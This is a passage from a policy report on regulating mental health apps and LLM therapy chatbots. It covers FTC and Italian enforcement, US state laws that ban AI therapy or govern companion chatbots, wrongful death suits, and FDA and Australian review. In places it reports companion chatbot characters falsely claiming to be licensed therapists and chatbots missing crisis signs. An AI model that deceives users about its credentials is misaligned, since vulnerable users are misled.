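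The next two cases were about data. BetterHelp and Cerebral both connect customers with human clinicians online, so neither case was about software as a treatment. BetterHelp had promised to keep customers' health information private, but it shared email addresses and intake questionnaire answers with Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. In 2023 it agreed to stop sharing health data for advertising and to pay $7.8 million in refunds, an average of $9.75 for each of the roughly 800,000 eligible customers. That is much less than the price of a week's service. BetterHelp admitted no wrongdoing and called its practices standard for the industry. This claim is plausible, since many apps in Huckvale and colleagues' audit sent data to Facebook or Google.

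In 2024, Cerebral settled FTC allegations that it had given data on nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as LinkedIn and TikTok through tracking tools, and had made subscriptions hard to cancel. It paid $5.1 million for refunds, and $2 million of a $10 million penalty because it could not afford the rest. The settlement order banned it from using health information for most advertising.

The three companies paid about $17 million in total over eight years, in a market of tens of thousands of apps. Only the Lumosity case was about whether a product worked. The FTC also has few ways to punish a first offence. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended its main way of recovering customers' money in federal court, so it now depends heavily on settlements and on specific rules that carry penalties.

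### Replika in Italy and the FTC's chatbot inquiry

European data authorities can move faster once they decide to act. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority objected that Replika had no age check and gave replies unsuitable for children and emotionally fragile people. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for lacking a valid legal basis for its use of data, an adequate privacy notice and effective age verification.

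The authority could suspend the service's data processing before finishing its case, which would be useful against a dangerous chatbot. But it was enforcing data law and did not have to decide whether Replika helped or harmed lonely people, so a company with a good privacy notice and a working age check could still offer an untested companion chatbot.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, before and after launch, and how they make money from user engagement. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies must answer, but the orders do not require them to change their products. The FTC began an earlier study of social media and video services under the same power in December 2020 and published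 its report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029.

### What the state therapy laws prohibit

Published counts of state bans on AI therapy differ. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) counts six states with laws aimed at AI therapy, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts at least eight, including Utah and Delaware. The differences come mostly from what counts as a ban. Five of Ruder's seven states prohibit companies from offering AI therapy, while Colorado and Tennessee mainly restrict what companies may claim.

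Several other states have followed the model of the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025. The act bars anyone from offering or advertising therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban mentions AI but also covers services that don't use it. The act defines therapy as any service to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, which might cover a meditation app, but it exempts public self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. So the worry app would probably be legal in Illinois if marketed as a way to have calmer days, but probably illegal if marketed as a treatment for generalized anxiety disorder, even with fixed text and no AI.

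The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits companies from offering an AI system that is "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Companies also may not state or imply that their system is a therapist or can provide such care, or knowingly program it to make that claim.

Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont joined them in 2026. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) differs from the Illinois law in important ways, although Moen describes it as an almost word-for-word copy of the Illinois structure. The Rhode Island act exempts AI tools that the FDA has cleared, and it lets AI talk to a clinician's established patients if they consent. It sets penalties only for breaches of confidentiality, so a company that violates the ban itself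 faces an investigation but no fine under the act.

For companies, Colorado's law is much narrower than a ban on AI therapy chatbots. *House Bill 26-1195* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) forbids any suggestion in an AI system's "advertising, interface, or outputs" that it provides psychotherapy or is equivalent to a licensed therapist. A company could apparently still offer Coloradans an LLM that teaches CBT exercises if it made no such claim, although *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that the law prohibits AI therapy chatbots.

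| State | What a company may not do | Consequence | Reach to a general-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Offer or advertise therapy without a licensed professional | Up to $10,000 per violation | Unlikely unless the company presents it as therapy |
| Nevada | Offer AI specifically programmed for care, or present AI as a therapist | Up to $15,000 per violation | Covers claims the company makes or knowingly programs, but probably not ordinary support |
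| Maine | Offer or advertise therapy without a licensed professional | Treated as an unfair trade practice | Unlikely, as in Illinois |
| Rhode Island | The same | Investigation; no fine for breaking the ban | Unlikely, as in Illinois |
| Vermont | Offer mental health services without a professional | Attorney general or private suit | Unlikely, though there is no self-help exemption |
| Colorado | Claim that AI provides psychotherapy or equals a therapist | Consumer protection law | Yes, including claims in the chatbot's replies |
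| Tennessee | Advertise or represent AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 per violation; private suits | Yes, but only for such claims |

The five state bans on offering therapy have much the same gap as device law when applied to ChatGPT. OpenAI does not offer therapy, so the request for an eight-week anxiety course, and the chatbot's answer, would probably be legal in all five states. Slingshot AI, which presents its chatbot as mental health support, blocked users in Illinois and told them that the law did not restrict unregulated chatbots. Its reading of the statute is sound, though the company has an obvious interest in saying so.

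The bans can also block products that the FDA has authorized. Illinois and Nevada do not exempt these products. The Vermont General Assembly's *No. 156* (2026) allows them if a mental health professional prescribes or recommends them. Colorado exempts them only if they do "not diagnose or treat mental health disorders", so its exemption would not cover an LLM tool that the FDA had cleared to treat depression.

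Limbic's telephone agent, which the FDA has admitted to its TEMPO pilot, would face different rules in each state:

- **Illinois and Nevada:** Licensed therapists may not let AI conduct therapy with their patients, so supervision would not make the calls legal.
- **Colorado:** The clinician would have to take part in the call in real time, which would remove most of the saving in labour.
- **Rhode Island:** The agent could call a clinician's established patients who had consented.

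Medicare could therefore pay for a service in some states that clinicians in others are not allowed to use. The state laws also differ on research. Those in Vermont, Colorado and Rhode Island exempt studies overseen by an ethics board, but those in Illinois and Nevada do not. An Illinois researcher might argue that trial participants are not "the public". Nevada bans making such a system available to any person in the state, so repeating the Therabot trial there would be legally risky.

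### Duties to disclose and to respond in a crisis

Utah permits mental health chatbots but regulates how they behave. According to Moen, companies must disclose that the chatbot is AI before first use, after seven days away and whenever a user asks. They may not sell users' health information or what users type, or use it to target advertising. The fine is up to $2,500 per violation. A company gains a defence in court if it files a safety policy that covers the involvement of licensed therapists and testing before release. This defence is one of the few incentives in state law to test a chatbot, though the testing concerns risk and not benefit.

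Utah's definition covers generative chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. A chatbot character presented as a therapist would fit easily. A general-purpose chatbot might fit if its maker promoted it for emotional support, but that would be harder to argue.

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, and those in New York, California and Hawaii had taken effect, according to Tobey and colleagues. All twelve laws require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI, detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer users to crisis services. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day in penalties. In California, injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

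Whether these two laws apply to ChatGPT depends on their definitions. According to a California Assembly analysis, California's law covers systems capable of "meeting a user's social needs", for instance by acting human and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations and comforts people arguably does this, whatever its maker calls it. New York's definition is narrower because the system must also, for example, ask unprompted questions about emotions. Tobey and colleagues report that the laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, which take effect in 2027, cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation. These laws will apply much more clearly to general-purpose chatbots.

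Connecticut's law departs furthest from regulating by intended use. With narrow exceptions, it bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of "offering mental health services". Nearly every capable LLM can do that, so the law could force companies to restrict what their chatbots discuss with minors or to block minors from using them.

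McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies have tried to write AI chatbot safety rules to exempt some of their key products.

A company could also have a written crisis protocol and still miss as many crisis referrals as ChatGPT did in Common Sense Media's tests. Rhode Island will require annual reports on how often safety protocols activate, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026). But activation counts don't include missed crises, so a detector that activated 1,000 times could have caught every crisis or missed another 400.

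A few legislatures have dealt with part of this problem. Oregon requires companies to use clinical best practices when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a referral, and Hawaii requires evidence-based methods for measuring such thoughts. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that in September 2026 California added independent child safety audits for companion chatbots and let harmed children sue. These audits could directly measure crises that chatbots miss, if the auditors test for them.

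### Whether the bans take help away

Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that Nevada could deny residents a safe and effective treatment. Supporters of bans acknowledge the provider shortage behind this objection. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products* notes that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. Padilla's bill passed the legislature with final votes of 40–0 and 74–1, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

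Trials have not yet shown that LLM therapy tools are "safe and effective," and users lose little from a ban on a product that barely helps them.

A stronger version of the objection is that someone in rural Nevada who loses access to a purpose-built tool may not find a therapist and may well ask ChatGPT instead, which the ban leaves available. ChatMind did not outperform ChatGPT in its trial, so switching might make no difference to the person's depression. But it could matter in a crisis, because companies that build a tool for therapy can design its checks and human follow-up for that purpose.

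A ban also removes a company's reason to run better trials in the state, since even a good result would not make the product legal there. Vermont's version seems better on this point because it leaves a route to market through research, FDA authorization and a clinician's recommendation. But it still does not help the people the objection is about, who cannot find a clinician.

### Wrongful death and product liability suits

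In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after forming an intense attachment to a character on the service. Her suit included claims of negligence, product liability and wrongful death, the last of which lets relatives seek compensation. To win on product liability, a family has to show that a dangerous design or inadequate warnings caused the death. For some product liability claims, the family does not have to show that the company was careless.

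Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's replies as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. She was not prepared to treat the replies as protected speech at that stage, and she accepted that the app could be a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with the families in this case and several others, before a higher court had ruled on the speech question.

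Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. They alleged that OpenAI had designed the chatbot to encourage emotional dependence and released GPT-4o without enough safety testing. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, arguing that ChatGPT had directed their son to seek help more than 100 times, that he had broken the company's terms of use and that he had been at risk before he used the chatbot. OpenAI faced seven more lawsuits that month, some over suicides and others over delusions or breakdowns.

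OpenAI will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen such conversations, since it has published its own estimates of how common they are. Causation is the more difficult issue for the families. A civil court generally asks whether the product more likely than not caused the harm. If the only evidence were statistical, the probability of causation would be

(RR − 1) / RR,

where RR is the relative risk, meaning how many times more common the harm is among users than it would be among the same people without the product. A chatbot that doubled the risk of suicide would give (2 − 1) / 2, or exactly 50%, which is not quite enough. No study has measured this ratio for ChatGPT.

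The families' lawyers can show a jury what the chatbot wrote, which is better evidence than a ratio. Clinicians who treated the worry app's users would have nothing comparable. But a jury cannot tell from a transcript what the person would have done without the chatbot, so OpenAI's argument about earlier risk is still serious.

Lawsuits have led companies to change their products before any verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. No regulator ordered either change. However, product liability does not address tools that fail to help. Someone who spends a year using an ineffective depression app has lost time and money, but would struggle to prove an injury.

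### Chatbots that claim a licence

Pennsylvania instead relied on licensing law when it sued Character.AI in 2026 over bots that posed as licensed clinicians. State licensing laws forbid people to practise medicine without a licence or to present themselves as licensed when they are not. Under this theory, the state does not have to prove that anyone was hurt or that the advice was bad, and a court can order the conduct to stop.

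Character.AI mainly responds to such complaints by saying that its characters are fictional, that users create many of them and that it displays disclaimers. A disclaimer is a weak defence if a user asks whether the character is really a psychiatrist and the character says yes. The company's stronger argument is that legislatures wrote licensing laws for people, and software cannot hold or lose a licence. The state therefore has to persuade the court that the company itself practises, or claims to practise, through a character that someone else may have written.

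If the state wins, it will be able to act against therapist characters without a new AI statute. The same legal theory would be of little use against a chatbot that gives identical advice but discloses that it is an AI. The California suit over unlicensed medical advice from ChatGPT tests that harder case, since the complaint is about the advice rather than a false title.

### Federal attempts to override state law

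In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump's Executive Order 14365 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome and the Commerce Department to evaluate such laws by March 11, 2026. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress.

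It had made little progress by the middle of 2026. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had not published its evaluation and that the Justice Department's only action had been a lawsuit in Colorado. That lawsuit concerned Colorado's general AI law, which legislators have since amended, not its rules on psychotherapy. In September, according to WilmerHale, leading AI executives met Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation.

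The therapy laws would be harder to overturn than most AI regulation because they rely largely on the states' long-established power to license professionals. The executive order also exempted child safety laws from the federal legislation it told officials to propose. This exemption would help companion chatbot laws that protect minors, but not bans on AI therapy for adults.

Federal device law separately bars states from adding their own requirements for a device's safety or effectiveness to the federal ones. The Supreme Court has applied this bar to devices with premarket approval but has mostly refused to apply it to devices with 510(k) clearance, because that process establishes only equivalence. An LLM therapist that the FDA authorized through a De Novo request would fall between the two, since the agency would have reviewed its evidence and written special controls for it. Its maker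 could argue that those controls override Nevada's ban, and Nevada could reply that the ban regulates the practice of therapy, not the device.

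## What the history of apps predicts for LLM therapy tools

Six patterns from the app years are the basis for predictions about LLM tools that can be checked against events from 2023 to 2026. These predictions are easier to get right than real forecasts because much of what happened is already known, so one that failed is more informative than one that held.

| Prediction | Record of the apps | What would count against it |
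|---|---|---|
| Makers word their claims to stay in the wellness category | Most new health apps in 2020 were for wellness | Companies openly sell LLM tools as treatments |
| Few makers seek FDA authorization | First authorization nine years after the stores opened; fewer than 20 among tens of thousands of apps by late 2025 | Many LLM tools go through FDA review |
| Authorized tools struggle unless someone pays | Pear went bankrupt less than six years after its first authorization | An authorized LLM tool thrives without insurers |
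| App stores do not test benefit | No general requirement since 2008 | Apple or Google asks for a study |
| Penalties come late, for privacy or advertising | FTC settlements 4, 9 and 10 years after launch | Early cases about injuries |
| The tools with evidence are not the ones most people use | About 2% of apps had any published study in 2018 | A well-tested tool becomes one of the most used |

### How the predictions have done

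Developers released more than 90,000 health apps in 2020, most of them for "wellness management", according to *Regulatory considerations to keep pace with innovation in digital health products*. Makers of LLM tools have mostly chosen the same category. *The TEMPO program and the future of digital mental health regulation* (Parks and Shick, 2026) says that many of these products do not openly advertise themselves as treatments, even though they do much of what a therapist does. OpenAI likewise said that ChatGPT Health was not for diagnosis or treatment. The prediction about wellness wording was therefore right about what companies write, but not about what some chatbots write. Characters on companion services have claimed to be licensed therapists, and the history of apps did not prepare regulators for products that make up their own claims.

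The evidence so far also fits the prediction about authorization, but supports it only weakly. The FDA has authorized no LLM tool for mental health in the four years since ChatGPT's release, but it authorized no mental health apps in the first four years of the app stores either. If LLM tools took as long as apps did, the first authorization would come in late 2031.

Parks and Shick, who consult for the industry, blame the cost and uncertainty of FDA review. A company with a generative AI product has to go through a series of meetings, each taking months, to find out what it must prove.

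No LLM tool has been authorized yet, so it is too early to say whether authorized ones will struggle without a payer. Healthcare Brew's *New year, new digital therapeutics pilot* (2026) reports that Pear had struggled to get insurers to pay for apps that it priced at more than $1,000. Medicare's billing codes for digital treatments have required authorization since 2025, so Parks and Shick go too far in saying that authorization has so far brought no commercial advantage, though the codes have yet to make any product a clear success.

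The prediction about app stores was entirely correct. Apple and Google added declarations and labels in 2026, but neither began asking for evidence of benefit. App store rules also matter less than they used to, because anyone can open ChatGPT in a browser.

The prediction about penalties failed, although Italy's fine against the maker of Replika fit the old pattern. Character Technologies agreed to settle Megan Garcia's wrongful death suit a little over three years after Character.AI launched, compared with four years for the fastest of the FTC's three settlements. That gap is small, and a settlement is not a penalty imposed by a court. The bigger change is that Garcia sued over a death, whereas none of the FTC's three cases concerned an injury.

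The apps only partly supported the last prediction, since Headspace was both popular and repeatedly tested. The LLM tools fit it much better. Researchers gave Therabot to 106 people in its trial, while OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users for ChatGPT. The ChatMind trial included ChatGPT as a comparison, but three weeks in a small trial is very little evidence for the most widely used product in the field.

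### Australia's exclusion and its review

Australia drew the boundary of device regulation differently from the United States. In February 2021, the government excluded 15 kinds of software, including some digital mental health tools. Mental health tools, including CBT programs, qualified if they followed established clinical guidelines and showed users which ones. They qualified even if they met the definition of a medical device, according to The Medical Republic's *Digital mental health tools in TGA crosshairs*. An official of the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), the country's device regulator, said excluded products generally pose very little risk or have other oversight.

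This boundary depends more on a tool's content than on its maker's claims. In Australia, the maker of the untested worry app could apparently have claimed that it treats generalized anxiety disorder and still avoided review by citing a guideline that recommends CBT. The maker would have had no reason to avoid the word "treats", but changing the boundary does not by itself lead to trials, so buyers would have had no more evidence than before.

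LLM therapy tools are a poor fit for the exclusion. The TGA says that a service using a novel treatment still in trials does not qualify, because clinicians do not yet widely accept the treatment. A company would also struggle to show that a chatbot's replies follow a guideline when nobody has seen them in advance. Some LLM therapy tools may therefore already need authorization in Australia, whether or not the exclusion changes.

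The TGA reviewed its software rules in 2024. Its *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concluded that most of the 15 exclusions remained appropriate but that the one for digital mental health tools was "no longer appropriate" and needed urgent review. The TGA was concerned that some excluded software had become more complex and used more AI. The Medical Republic reported that about two-thirds of respondents wanted certain mental health tools brought back under regulation.

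The urgent review has been slow. The regulator surveyed 42 consumers and 79 professionals between December 2025 and February 2026 (TGA, *Digital Mental Health Tools User Survey*, 2026). Most consumers (78%) thought someone should check or approve these tools before release. Their most common reason for trusting a tool was feeling better after using it, which is the same weak evidence that an uncontrolled pilot provides. Sixteen professionals, or 22%, had seen or experienced an adverse event with a tool. The sample was small, and people who have seen something go wrong may be more likely to answer such a survey.

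In July and August 2026, the TGA was still collecting information from accredited service providers to help it develop options, according to its *Digital mental health tools*. The exclusion remained in force, according to TGA guidance.

Australia's regulator took more than four years to conclude that its exclusion was wrong, and a year later it had not replaced the exclusion. This supports a forecast that device law will change slowly, but not that regulators will always loosen their rules, because Australia was reconsidering its exclusion while the FDA was widening its wellness policy.

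Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that Australia's lower house has passed an amendment to online safety law that would require online services to protect children from companion chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence. The amendment would not ban children from using chatbots.

### Whether TEMPO will end like Pre-Cert

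The FDA tried to find a new regulatory route for software through its Pre-Cert pilot, which ended in 2022 without one. The TEMPO pilot differs from Pre-Cert in most details, though it might look like a second attempt.

| | Pre-Cert | TEMPO |
|---|---|---|
| What the FDA assesses first | The company | A particular device for a stated use |
| Participants | Nine companies, chosen in 2017 | Four by August 2026, with room for about 40 |
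| Benefit to the company | The prospect of a shorter review, or none for lower-risk software | Permission to offer a device before review |
| Source of payment | None | Medicare's ACCESS model |
| How the FDA learns | Partly from mock reviews of software it had already authorized | From patients who use unauthorized devices |
| What comes next | A new system that needed Congress | An ordinary application for authorization |

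Citeline's *Digital Health Precertification*, an opinion article, argues that Pre-Cert faltered because the FDA had not sufficiently considered Congress. TEMPO avoids that problem by relying on enforcement discretion, which the agency already has.

TEMPO also deals with payment, which Pre-Cert did not. *Comprehensive Analysis of Clinical Studies and Regulations of Therapeutic Applications* describes Pear's Somryst as the first product cleared under Pre-Cert, but legally it went through an ordinary 510(k), and Pear still went bankrupt. ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Companies struggle to win authorization and payment without data from real use, and payers are reluctant to adopt a product without them. TEMPO lets companies earn money while they collect those data. Morgan Lewis (2025) notes that they could charge for a device that would otherwise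 count as investigational.

The pace has increased considerably. Medicare began paying for authorized digital treatments in January 2025, more than sixteen years after the app stores opened. By late August 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release, a Medicare patient with depression could talk to Limbic's AI voice agent by phone, according to Innolitics.

TEMPO therefore has a better chance than Pre-Cert of leading to an authorized product. It also exposes patients to more risk, since Pre-Cert's mock reviews could not hurt anyone. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for their uses in the pilot. The agency also has not settled how much weight the pilot data will carry later. Parks and Shick note that companies may still need a sham-controlled trial. If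 they do, TEMPO will only have delayed their main expense.

Parks and Shick are enthusiastic about the pilot partly because they expect participating companies to run a formal quality management system, with procedures for designing, monitoring and correcting a product. Makers of apps under the older enforcement discretion policy need no such system. This is an improvement, but a less certain one than they suggest, because FDA expects participants to comply in general but lets them ask for exemptions from some of the quality rules.

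They also say that the only TEMPO applications they know of that received active attention from the FDA used LLMs. They base this on the companies they work with. But only two of the four technologies in the final selection use generative AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*, and one of those is for high blood pressure.

If the pilot goes well, Parks and Shick want the FDA to exempt well-understood digital treatments from 510(k) review. Makers would register their products and run a quality system but would not need a costly trial first. The worry app's maker could then advertise a treatment without showing that it works, much as it could under class I of Europe's old directive.

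Familiar technology can be unsafe too. *Mapping the evidence supporting FDA-authorized digital therapeutics, before and after authorization* cites an online training program for people with suicidal thoughts that increased self-harm. The program could still have passed an inspection of its quality system.

### Where the comparison with apps breaks down

Users decide what to use a general-purpose chatbot for, so most emotional support from AI will probably remain outside FDA review, even if the agency authorizes several therapy tools.

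Regulators could instead look at what products do. The TGA took this approach to AI scribes, which write up doctors' consultations. Their makers say the software only summarizes notes, but users reported that it often proposes diagnoses or treatments. The TGA concluded that scribes that do this appear to be medical devices, and that companies may be supplying them illegally.

LLM replies differ from user to user, so reviewers can only sample them, and authorization is likely to take longer than it did for apps. Lawsuits may move faster because each conversation leaves a written record that lawyers can use.

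Model changes make it harder for evidence to catch up with use, because a chatbot's maker can replace the whole model while a trial is still running. Limbic's similar results with four different LLMs suggest that a company can reduce this problem by building enough structure around the model. Regulators can also approve some changes in advance, but Australia's proposal for doing so covers only relatively low-risk changes, according to The Medical Republic's *TGA giving AI updates a longer leash*. Replacing the model behind a therapy chatbot would be hard to describe as low-risk.

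The difference in scale is easy to underestimate. The eight largest apps in Baumel and colleagues' tally had at least 50 million installs. At the median retention rate, the number of people still opening them on day 30 would have been about

50,000,000 × 0.033 = 1.65 million.

OpenAI's estimates imply that about 1.5 million people show signs of suicidal planning or intent on ChatGPT each week. That is roughly as many people as keep using the eight biggest apps combined. The comparison is rough because the app figure relies on minimum install counts and the median app's retention, and popular apps probably keep more of their users. But the difference in scale helps explain why harms that might have gone unnoticed among app users reached the courts so quickly. Large-scale use should reveal rare harms sooner, if companies look for them or let outsiders do so.

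Deaths allegedly linked to chatbots have already led to earlier action on safety than the history of apps would predict. Within four years of ChatGPT's release, families had sued and a dozen states had passed companion chatbot laws, without waiting for device regulators. These lawsuits and laws give companies little reason to prove that their tools help, so evidence about benefit could still be lacking after safety rules are in place.

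Chatbot companies can also fix a problem for all their users at once. Each app developer had to correct a wrong helpline number separately, whereas OpenAI's October 2025 update changed crisis replies across a service with more than 800 million weekly users. This is the best reason to expect safety to improve faster than the history of apps suggests. But a bad update reaches users just as quickly. An audit of a chatbot could also be out of date within weeks, whereas the 2018 and 2019 audits described the app market reasonably well for years.
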